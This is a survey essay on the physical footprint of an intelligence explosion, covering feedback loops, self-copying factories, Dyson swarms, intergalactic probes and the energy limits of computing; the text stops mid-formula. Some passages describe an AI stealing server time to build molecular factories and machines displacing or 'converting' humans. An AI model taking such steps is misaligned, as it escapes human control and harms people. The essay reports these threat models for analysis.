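# Whether an intelligence explosion must reshape the physical universe or could leave almost no trace

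## What is an intelligence explosion, and what are the two pictures of its physical effects?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise of machine intelligence far beyond the human level, driven by machines helping to build better machines. People who take the idea seriously disagree about what it would do to the physical world. In one picture, a matter-transforming explosion, the machines convert ever more matter and energy into computers, factories and probes, eventually consuming planets and stars. In the other, a lean explosion, the gains come mainly from better software and more efficient hardware, so the machines need little matter, and someone (perhaps the machines themselves) may dismantle the equipment once it is no longer needed. The two differ in their footprint, which covers the matter moved, the energy used, the heat released and how long the changes last.

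### Good's argument and the feedback loop

The classic statement of the intelligence explosion is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes the passage but stops just before this condition. The condition matters for the physical effects because a machine under control stops growing when its owners want it to.

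Good's machine was modest by later standards. He pictured a large artificial neural network with millions of units working in parallel, perhaps linked by tiny short-range radio transmitters, alongside a large conventional computer. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, he estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, and he guessed that doubling the cost of a machine with ordinary human ability would make it ultraintelligent. He came closest to discussing physical expansion when he replied to a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". His argument doesn't depend on using planets or stars. He was wrong to forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth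 century, but his expectation that it would use a large neural network has held up much better.

A machine that can design a better machine will cause an intelligence explosion only if each improvement is large enough to bring about the next. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in December 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In Chicago k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the operators shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. For machine intelligence, a k below 1 would mean a "fizzle", in which each further gain takes exponentially more computing and reinvestment soon stalls. With k slightly above 1, AI would become part of a world economy that accelerates gradually. An intelligence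 explosion would need a k well above 1 and returns that arrive quickly. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, and he treats the size of the returns as an open problem.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models the same problem with the equation $dA/dt = gA^r$, where A is the capability of an AI system and g is a constant. Growth is exponential when r = 1 and slower when r is below 1. When r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential, and in the model A reaches infinity on a finite date. Hardly anyone expects a physical process to do so. The model must fail before that date, either because capability reaches a ceiling or because the generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop, cannot get any shorter. An improvement to software can go into use as soon as it works, while a new chip factory takes years to build, so the generation time is much longer for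 a loop that runs through factories.

### Inward and outward explosions

*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes two ways computing power can grow. In an inward explosion, machines turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, until it becomes computronium, which computes as much per unit of matter as physics permits. In an outward explosion, machines turn ever more matter into computers of fixed efficiency, until they have used up all the convertible matter they can reach, which might mean the Earth, the galaxy or the universe.

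Hutter is mainly interested in what outsiders would notice, meaning ordinary humans whose own thinking does not speed up. During an inward explosion, they would see the machines' activity become too fast to understand. For a while they could record it and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Then events would become too fast to record, and outsiders could measure only coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. He compares this to watching a black hole from a safe distance, since outsiders would see an interesting physical phenomenon but no longer recognise a society in it. He supports this with information theory. Machines have good reasons to compress what they store and send, and perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise.

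An outward explosion leaves the bystanders worse off. They soon compete with the machines for resources and lose. They can flee for a time, but the machines' frontier may eventually approach the speed of light, at which point it overtakes them, "ending or converting the outsiders' existence" in his words.

He thought in 2012 that the technological explosion already under way was going in both directions, towards more computers and faster ones, and that outside constraints would determine the balance between them. Expansion usually follows the easiest path. Going outward now means going into the deep sea or space, which is expensive, while people can design virtual worlds to suit themselves. This gives some reason to expect an inward drift, but only while space remains expensive. His scenarios, which he calls caricatures, also depend on the assumption that an explosion requires growing hardware.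 He finds it implausible that one could happen on fixed computing resources, even with better algorithms.

### Three feedback loops and what they demand

Others take the software-only case much more seriously. In 2025, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguished three feedback loops by what the machines improve. Each loop has different physical requirements.

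| Feedback loop | What improves | Physical demands |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods, data | At first only the chips and power supply already in place |
| Chip technology | The design of chips and of the tools that make them | New or refitted factories and a turnover of old chips; the total mass of hardware can stay level |
| Chip production | The number of chips | More factories, and more mines, power stations and robots to serve them |

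The chip-production loop is an outward explosion in Hutter's sense, and the chip-technology loop is an inward one. The software loop is neither, because it changes neither the amount of matter used nor the efficiency of the hardware.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out a model, common in recent work, in which that loop could explode by itself. The total labour that AI systems supply is L = CA, where C is the computing power they run on and A now stands for how efficiently their software uses it. More or better chips raise C, and better software raises A. With C held constant, the exponent in the growth equation becomes r = 1 + λ − β. λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers' efforts add up when many work at the same time, and β measures how fast new ideas become harder to find. If λ is larger than β, r exceeds 1 and efficiency grows explosively on the existing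 machines.

This does not flatly contradict Hutter, because the model measures labour, meaning more work of the same quality from the same chips. Hutter holds that speed is not intelligence, and that a program that merely computes the same answers faster is no cleverer. The 2026 analysis concedes much of this. It describes the result as an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and treats the model as a lower bound because the machines could also research how to become more intelligent. The leanest version of the lean picture depends on how far they would get on fixed hardware, which is unsettled.

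Recent growth does not isolate the effect of the software loop either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, estimated that the number of AI systems companies could run at near-frontier ability was on course to grow about 25-fold a year. Extra chips accounted for a factor of 2.5 and more efficient running for a factor of 10. But the factor of 10 also reflects a good deal of hardware growth, because it tracks gains in training, where the raw computing used in the largest runs had been growing 4.5-fold a year and the efficiency of the algorithms threefold.

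The loops can also follow one another. In the fast scenario that Yudkowsky describes, an AI first rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on existing servers, "without the need to build new chip factories first". By the time those gains run out, it is capable enough to solve problems in protein chemistry. It orders custom molecules from commercial laboratories by email, uses them to make molecular factories, and then builds much faster processors. An explosion can begin with few physical effects and later transform matter, so small effects early on are weak evidence about how large the final ones will be.

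### How much matter, and for how long?

Hutter's distinction between inward and outward explosions doesn't settle how much matter an inward explosion uses. The amount is fixed but could be large, since Hutter mentions converting the whole Earth into computronium. The distinction also covers only how the machinery grows, not what happens to it afterwards. It is more useful to ask separately how much matter the explosion uses and how long the changes last.

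Whether an intelligence explosion would seem to change much physically depends on where the observer is. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a planet covered in computers running on the sunlight that reaches it would still be faint beside its star, even though the change would be total for anyone living there. A distant observer can hope to detect waste heat, the energy that leaves a machine as heat after use and travels outward as infrared light. A Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures much of a star's light, would have to re-emit that energy as heat, which telescopes might detect. Astronomers have so far confirmed no technosignatures, the observable signs of technology beyond Earth. This gives rise to the Fermi paradox, the tension between the many places where technological life might have arisen and the absence of any sign of it.

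The two questions give four combinations. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) gives an example of a large and lasting footprint that would be hard to exceed. It models life that spreads between galaxies, and cites the intelligence explosion as one inspiration for its assumptions about technology. It rules out faster-than-light travel. In its most extreme scenarios, expanding civilizations get energy by converting a significant fraction of the universe's matter, including dark matter, into waste radiation, and they do this quickly by the standards of natural processes. The paper assumes this conversion in order to study its effects on cosmology, and the assumption is not evidence that anyone could or would do it. The example is a useful limiting case because nothing could later restore such a universe to its earlier state.

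A large footprint can also be temporary. Suppose machines surround a star with collectors, spend a thousand years on one enormous calculation, store the answer and then let the collectors fall into the star. The system would glow in the infrared during that millennium, but an astronomer who looked before or after it would see an ordinary star. If the builders took a planet apart to make the collectors, however, the loss of the planet would be permanent.

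Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) discusses the physicist Frank Wilczek's picture of an intelligence with a small and lasting footprint. In his picture, a civilization based on information processing gains most from speed and from close integration of its parts, and both favour compactness. The result could be a very advanced intelligence that stays in interstellar space for ages and is almost impossible to detect. Centauri Dreams objects that such a civilization presumably began as a biological one and would have left the usual detectable traces on the way to its compact state, unless that stage was very short.

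*The Dark Planet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes something similar closer to a star. Compact, cold computronium would sit in the outer reaches of a solar system, where the low temperature would reduce the energy needed to erase a bit and the machine would look like dead rock. One commenter objects that the builders would give up far more energy than the added efficiency would save. This objection is weaker if the machine has a limited task than if the aim is to compute as much as possible.

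However, a quiet expansion could still be large. Live Science's *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* reports a proposal in which civilizations with self-sustaining, AI-run industry in space lose interest in "loud" empires but keep expanding in a "quiet" mode to survive, preserve knowledge and make scientific observations. Many modest outposts could add up to a great deal of matter without any one standing out.

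The remaining combination, small and temporary, is the dismantling scenario. Machines improve one another mainly through software, in existing data centres or a few new ones. Once they reach the results that they or their owners wanted, someone stores the results, switches the machines off and recycles the parts. Good asked in passing whether an ultraintelligent machine should be dismantled when it becomes obsolete, but he listed this among the ethical problems, next to whether a machine could feel pain, and drew no conclusion about its physical effects. The scenario is a possibility to examine rather than a forecast. It requires software improvements to produce most of the gains, a record that fits into little matter, and a reason to stop while further gains are still possible. It also requires restraint in using the results, because a stored design for a better factory takes up almost no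 room only until somebody builds it.

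## How would an intelligence explosion turn planets and stars into machinery?

Building that factory is the first step in expanding outward. The full sequence goes from automated research to robots, then to factories that copy themselves, and then to mines beyond Earth, solar collectors around the Sun, and probes to other stars and galaxies. Each stage makes the machines or gathers the energy for the next. Whether an AI could do all this is a separate question from whether it would want to.

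### From research to robots

Automated research uses chips and electricity to produce designs, first for better algorithms and later for robots and factories. It is unsettled whether AI can keep improving its own algorithms in a self-sustaining loop, though past data suggest a good chance that it can, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Machinery designs also require someone to build and test prototypes, so some technologies may have to wait until there is more physical equipment for experiments.

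*The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) for Forethought, describes a stage in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect this industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and run more slowly, because building robots takes longer than copying software.

The first gains would come from making better use of human labour. AI systems could watch manual workers through phone cameras, coach them in real time and reorganise the firms they work for. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a roughly tenfold total gain. These gains could not be repeated, because human bodies can work only so fast.

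Robots would have to take over from there, and there are few of them now. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, is about 570,000 a year and takes eight years to double. The scarcest parts for humanoids are precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. The world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, they think making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly feasible, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume human engineers and workers throughout, so their figures describe the period before robots build robots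 in large numbers.

### How fast could factories copy themselves?

A self-copying industry takes in ore and energy and produces more of itself. A network of factories can do this if together they can make every machine in the network, even if no single robot can build another unaided.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of such a network in two ways. Each year American manufacturers add value equal to about half the value of their plant and equipment, so if all that added value went into new plant and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 humanoid that worked day and night at twice the ordinary pace would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and repay its cost in five months. But robots multiplying that fast would need new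 factories within weeks, and allowing for this raises the estimate to about a year. These numbers are rough, and the main text gives about a year while the appendix ends with "a few years".

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gets a similar answer from more detailed data. Binder starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, adds the equipment each industry holds, and replaces the workers with robots and chips. He then calculates how fast this economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calls this the von Neumann growth rate. Without any new technology, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. It would double every 20 months if the economy reinvested only half its output, and in nearly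 two years if it gave up fossil fuels.

The calculation gives a maximum speed under stated conditions. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely one is. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Replying to some of their doubts, Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of human workers. Governments could forbid the robots, but every government would have to agree.

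He is less convincing on raw materials. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so he expects costlier ores to slow growth very little. But that share reflects today's ores, so it is weak evidence about an economy thousands of times larger. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worked out that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Substitutes might solve this if they can be found.

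The doubling time could also shrink as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the robot population would double between one and five times for each doubling of its growth rate. They suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that evolution didn't necessarily produce the fastest possible replicator, so engineers might beat it. They might, but fruit flies have the advantage of eating food that other organisms have already made, and they don't need chip factories to reproduce.

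### Why the factories would have to leave Earth

Heat would soon stop this growth on Earth. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, whatever technology people use, as the physicist Tom Murphy explains on his blog, Do the Math. The world now uses about 20 terawatts of power. If that doubled every year, in about 13 years it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and the planet would become far too hot to live on.

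Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of that sunlight could run about 10<sup>14</sup> humanoid robots at 100 watts each. At 100 kilograms apiece, the robots would weigh 10<sup>16</sup> kilograms. That is enormous by the standards of human industry, but only about a thirty-millionth of the mass of Mercury. Turning planets into machinery would therefore require mining and manufacturing in space.

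No one has yet built a self-copying factory, though NASA had a design for one on the Moon in 1980. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes today's work on using local materials in space as an early precursor. He also reports SpaceX's long-range vision of making solar panels and radiators on the Moon and launching AI satellites into deep space with an electromagnetic launcher. He calls this an ambition rather than proven engineering.

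Ivliev thinks partial copying, with local repairs and spare parts, would be enough for slow expansion, but it wouldn't be enough for a planet-sized industry. A lunar factory that made everything except its own chips could grow no faster than its chip deliveries. Replicators also wear out, break down or get reassigned to other work (Freitas and Merkle, 2004, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*), so real growth would fall short of perfect doubling.

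### From a seed factory to the mass of Mercury

Suppose that someone nevertheless lands a complete self-copying factory of a million kilograms on Mercury. The number of doublings it needs to reach the planet's mass is

$$n = \log_2\left(\frac{3.3\times10^{23}\ \text{kg}}{10^{6}\ \text{kg}}\right) \approx 58.$$

At one year per doubling, this takes 58 years, and at one month per doubling, it takes about 5. If each of the first three doublings takes a year, and the doubling time then halves after every three doublings until it reaches a minimum of one week, the whole process takes a little under seven years. Armstrong and Sandberg, whose plan for Mercury appears below, mention a conservative 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a self-copying probe. It would need 500 years to replicate, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly, so 58 doublings would take 29,000 years. The size of the seed matters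 much less than the doubling time, since a seed a thousand times heavier saves only ten doublings.

Almost all the visible change comes at the end. The industry has used less than a thousandth of the planet when it is ten doublings away from using all of it.

Material is only half the problem, because the machines also have to lift the planet apart against its own gravity. For a sphere of uniform density this takes

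$$U = \frac{3GM^2}{5R} \approx 1.8\times10^{30}\ \text{J},$$

where G is the gravitational constant, M is Mercury's mass and R is its radius. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, so it would supply this energy in 79 minutes if machines could capture all of its light. Mercury itself catches very little of that light. With perfect panels covering its whole sunlit side, the lifting would still take about 340,000 years. The machines must therefore put collectors into orbit around the Sun before they do most of the lifting, and use the power to launch more material for more collectors.

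### Armstrong and Sandberg's Dyson swarm

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) design a project of this kind. They use exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Their two broad assumptions are that people will eventually be able to reproduce any natural process and that machines can do any task people can. They therefore treat AI and self-copying machines as available at some point in the next few millennia.

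One proposed Dyson sphere is a swarm of separate mirrors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. The mirrors focus sunlight on engines or solar cells, which can beam the power elsewhere. The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power is used to throw material into space. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and processing it and moving the collectors into orbit takes five years. In the model, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of it is removed in the last four years.

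The arithmetic holds up. One square kilometre of panels at Mercury's distance would supply about 0.3 gigawatts for lifting material. Lifting each kilogram takes nine megajoules, so the panels could lift about 5 billion kilograms in five years. Half of that material would make roughly 670 square kilometres of collectors at the weight Armstrong and Sandberg allow. If each five-year cycle multiplies the area by 670, six cycles, or 30 years, are enough to surround the Sun.

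The model's assumptions are much less certain than its arithmetic. Power is the only limit on growth, with no separate time allowed for building mines, refineries and launchers, which would have to multiply just as quickly. The paper briefly raises the problem of cooling the core, but heat looks like a more general problem. For every joule spent on lifting, the energy budget includes nine for processing and losses. If all of that became heat at Mercury during the final four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 kelvin to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Keeping it at 1,000 kelvin would make the job take more than 100,000 years. Most of the processing would therefore have to happen in space, where there is room for radiators.

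A Dyson swarm may not need a whole planet, though. Half of Mercury would provide enough material for mirrors equivalent to solid iron sheets half a millimetre thick, which the paper describes as ample. It predicts that the mirrors would be films about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts. The film alone would take about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, so machines could capture most of the Sun's light and leave the planet nearly intact.

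### Probes to other galaxies

Launching probes would take only a small share of the finished swarm's energy. Armstrong and Sandberg's probe design carries a 30-gram replicator, a small machine that can land on an asteroid and build larger ones. They base that weight on a comparison with nature, where an acorn of about a gram can build an oak. Very little of the weight is needed to store information, since a gram of diamond that encoded data in two kinds of carbon atom could hold more than all the data humanity had at the time.

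A launcher near the Sun accelerates the probe, but the probe must carry its own means of stopping, so a 30-gram replicator may need a rocket weighing tonnes. The table gives their three main designs. The last column assumes that all the swarm's power goes into launching the probes and that half of it reaches them.

| Rocket for stopping | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Mass of one probe | Galaxies within reach | Number of probes | Energy | Time to collect it |
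|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 231 million | 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> J | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 1.4 × 10<sup>30</sup> J | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 5.3 × 10<sup>29</sup> J | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the title is the time needed to collect the energy for the fusion design. It is hardly a practical launch schedule, since sending 1.5 billion probes in six hours means launching about 70,000 a second. The launcher is also a problem. An electromagnetic gun that accelerated its load at 100,000 times Earth's gravity would need a barrel about 60 million kilometres long, roughly the distance from Mercury to the Sun, to reach 80% of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg mention laser and particle beams as alternatives that need no barrel. If the replicator had to weigh 500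 tonnes, their upper limit, collecting the energy would take between 750 and 11,400 years, depending on the design, which is still short compared with a journey of billions of years.

They consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest points. A dust grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit a probe at 99% of light speed with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

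$$R = e^{dA\rho},$$

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. For the most distant targets this comes to about 31, which they round up to 40 probes per galaxy. Because ρ is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise the number to about 700 trillion. The slower designs need only two probes per galaxy, but they depend on nuclear rockets far better than any that exist. All the designs also need a machine that still works after travelling for up to billions of years.

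Once a replicator arrives, it would build its own swarm and send probes to the stars around it. Two or three generations could reach nearly every star in the target galaxies. Spreading through our own galaxy is much easier. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of light speed, which could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. Its kinetic energy is about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, roughly the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near the Earth in nine hours.

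The accelerating expansion of space limits how far a civilization could spread. A ship leaving now can never reach galaxies beyond the cosmic event horizon, even at almost the speed of light. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, puts that horizon about 16.7 billion light-years away. Any other civilization that is already expanding would close off part of the reachable volume.

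### Olson's model: turning matter into radiation

The outward path would end with civilizations consuming matter for energy, as in Olson's earlier paper, *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*. In his model, civilizations appear at random places and send out probes in every direction at a constant speed. After a set delay, they start turning the matter behind the probes into radiation. The regions they control grow and merge, and Olson describes this with equations borrowed from models of bubbles in the early universe.

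His scenarios convert between 1% and 5% of the universe's pressureless matter (ordinary and dark matter) into radiation. This would slightly alter the expansion of the universe, because radiation thins out faster than matter as space expands. Both spread through a larger volume, but radiation also loses energy as its wavelength stretches.

Olson assumes that almost all dark matter will stay out of reach, so nearly all of the 1% to 5% has to come from ordinary matter. Ordinary matter makes up about a sixth of all matter, so his range means converting roughly 6% to 30% of the ordinary matter in the universe. Stars hold less than 10% of it, so at the upper end the civilizations would also have to collect thin gas from within and between galaxies.

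Fusion could not convert much of the universe's matter into energy. Fusing hydrogen all the way to iron converts less than 1% of its mass, so even fusing all the ordinary matter in the universe would convert less than 0.2% of the total mass of ordinary and dark matter. To convert more, Olson suggests feeding matter into microscopic black holes. In theory, these give off Hawking radiation, which carries away their mass as energy that heat engines could use. Nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a black hole or knows how to make and feed a microscopic one. Olson calls his estimates of how much matter life could consume, and how fast, "effectively pure guesses", and the model still works if life consumes none.

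## How little matter and energy could an intelligence explosion use?

Olson's civilizations would use up a large share of the universe's ordinary matter, but thinking needs vastly less. The minimum energy physically required to erase information is tiny, and in principle a computer can work without erasing any. It is harder to say how close real machines could come to that minimum, and how far an intelligence explosion could get on thinking alone.

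### A billion minds for a thousand years

Suppose an intelligence explosion takes as much thinking as a billion human-level minds could do in a thousand years, which is about 3.16 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds. If each mind performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the whole job takes

$$10^{9}\times10^{15}\times3.16\times10^{10}\approx3\times10^{34}\ \text{operations}.$$

The least certain number here is the brain's computing speed. Hutter puts it at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, citing a 2005 book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and says that several methods agree on this range, including counting neurons and synapses and scaling up simulations of tiny parts of the brain. Other estimates vary more. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, thought 10<sup>15</sup> was more likely than not to be enough, but found anything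 from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> plausible. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated 10<sup>18</sup> for a simulation that tracks each neuron's firing and 10<sup>22</sup> for one that also tracks the electrical activity within neurons. The last two figures are for copying a brain in detail, which an AI may not need to do.

### The Landauer limit

The Landauer limit is the least heat a computer can release when it erases one bit, which means resetting it to 0 whatever its value was. A one-bit memory could be a box containing a single particle, which is in the left half for 0 and the right half for 1.

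1. Before the reset there are two possible states, and afterwards there is only one.
2. The basic laws of motion never merge two different states of the world into one. The lost difference must therefore survive somewhere else, such as in the jiggling of molecules around the memory.
3. Entropy, which measures disorder, is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states. Halving that number lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, so the surroundings must gain at least as much.
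4. Adding that much entropy as heat to surroundings at temperature T takes an energy of T times k ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to

$$E = kT\ln 2 = 1.38\times10^{-23}\times300\times0.693\approx2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{J}.$$

If each operation erases one bit, the billion minds thinking for a thousand years need about 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, or 25 gigawatt-hours. Their average power is 2.9 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle uses.

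One bit per operation is optimistic, however. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping a 16-bit answer discards at least 16 bits, and an ordinary chip also discards the intermediate results from hundreds of logic gates. For machines that work this way, discarding 100 or 1,000 bits per operation is more realistic.

| How the billion minds run | Energy for a thousand years | Average power |
|---|---|---|
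| At the Landauer limit, 1 bit erased per operation | 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> J | 2.9 kilowatts |
| At the limit, 100 bits per operation | 9 × 10<sup>15</sup> J | 290 kilowatts |
| At the limit, 1,000 bits per operation | 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> J | 2.9 megawatts |
| In human brains, at about 20 watts each | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> J | 20 gigawatts |
| On chips that do 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> J | 1 terawatt |

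The last row is close to recent AI chips. By Nvidia's specifications, its H100 chip of 2022 does about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> per joule, and newer chips are more efficient. At the H100's efficiency, the job would use as much energy as the world now uses in about 50 years. Spread over a thousand years, that would be about 5% of the world's present energy use.

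It would also need about one such chip per mind. If each chip and its share of a server weighed 15 kilograms, a billion of them would weigh 15 million tonnes, about three days of world steel production. Replacing them every ten years would multiply the total a hundredfold over a thousand years, unless someone recycled the old ones. Even with today's technology, then, this much thinking would strain the world's power supply but use very little of the planet's matter.

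The dispute about the brain matters more at higher estimates of its operations per second. At 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, machines at the limit that erased 1,000 bits per operation would need 2.9 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. At 10<sup>22</sup>, they would need 29 terawatts, more than the world uses now. An intelligence explosion that uses little energy therefore depends on AI not having to imitate the brain's biology closely.

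### How close have experiments come?

Physicists had no direct test of the limit for half a century, until Bérut and colleagues reported one in 2012 that used a microscopic bead as the memory. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) explains that laser light created two wells in which the bead could sit, and that physicists can use the bead's path and the shape of the wells to calculate the heat released. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) points out that the average heat reaches the limit only when erasure is very slow. Later tests listed in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) used tiny magnets, superconducting circuits and a single atom.

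Some experiments have erased a bit using less than kT ln 2 of energy by making one of the memory's two wells larger than the other. This doesn't violate Landauer's principle, because the particle's position is more uncertain in the larger well, so part of the entropy stays in the memory. Restoring the memory to its original condition uses up the energy saved.

In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of memory, which used a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current, in a niobium film 55 nanometres thick at 4.2 kelvin. An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth between two resting places while a magnetic sensor tracked it. In the best case, the work per cycle was four times the Landauer limit at that temperature. The team didn't measure erasure, because the method needs a steady back-and-forth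 push, which can't erase a bit in Landauer's sense. Their claim that erasure would take energy within ten times the limit comes from numerical analysis.

*Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports an estimate of five times the limit and a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips, but adds that refrigeration considerably reduces the advantage. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to room temperature. Counting that work brings the minimum energy for erasing a bit back up to exactly the room-temperature figure. Cold computers save energy at the limit only if they can shed heat into cold surroundings, as they might in deep space.

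### Computing without erasing

The limit applies to erasing information, and a computer doesn't have to erase any. An operation that turns each possible input into a different output can be run backwards, so it loses no information and has no minimum energy dissipation. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* gives this as the reason the mathematician John von Neumann was wrong to suppose, in the 1950s, that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy.

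The AND operation gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. The Toffoli gate avoids this loss of information by taking three bits and returning three. It leaves two bits unchanged and flips the third only when those two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores all three. With suitable inputs, Toffoli gates can carry out any digital computation.

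The drawback is that leftover bits pile up. Landauer thought they would soon fill the memory and gave up on the idea. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the leftover bits to their starting values. This takes twice as long, though in 1989 Bennett showed how to save much of the time by using slightly more memory. The computer must also keep its original input. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, describes a related trick in which a machine that holds two identical copies of some data can clear one without dissipating energy by subtracting the other from it.

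The loss of speed is a more serious drawback than the memory required. In theory, colliding balls could compute at full speed without losing any energy, but the slightest disturbance would ruin the calculation. Bennett's more robust designs use random molecular motion, with a gentle push in the right direction, to carry out each step, but the energy they use per step approaches zero only as their speed does. The copying of DNA into RNA may work in a similar way, since Bennett notes that it appears to be reversible in practice.

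Electronic circuits have the same tradeoff. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents software for designing reversible circuits, says that speed and energy trade off roughly one for one, and that the circuits need extra lines to hold the leftover bits. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the British company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that running a chip at half speed cuts its power to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same work for half the power. This saves energy but uses more matter. If the tradeoff held that far, cutting the billion minds' power from one terawatt to ten gigawatts would take 100 billion chips instead of one billion.

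The hardware is at an early stage. Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy in an August 2025 test than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Ice River changes its voltages gradually and recovers part of the energy for later operations. Earlier that year the company had said that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but Kahn (2025) noted that nobody had independently verified this. Vaire told eeNews Europe that it had kept the logic on its first chip simple to concentrate on the circuit that recycles the energy. A 30% saving is progress towards showing that the method works, but it is tiny compared with the gap to the Landauer limit, since today's chips use about 350,000 times the minimum even if each operation erases 1,000 bits.

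A reversible computer also needs energy to correct errors, because it must find wrong bits and erase them. By Lloyd's formula, erasing each wrong bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, so if one operation in a million went wrong, the billion minds would need only about three milliwatts for this. The actual power needed would be higher, because the circuits that look for errors also use energy and make mistakes. Bennett wrote in 2011 that the theory of how much energy error correction requires seemed to be in its infancy.

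### The most a kilogram could compute

How little matter could hold the billion minds? Lloyd's answer starts from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and it can therefore perform no more than

$$N=\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

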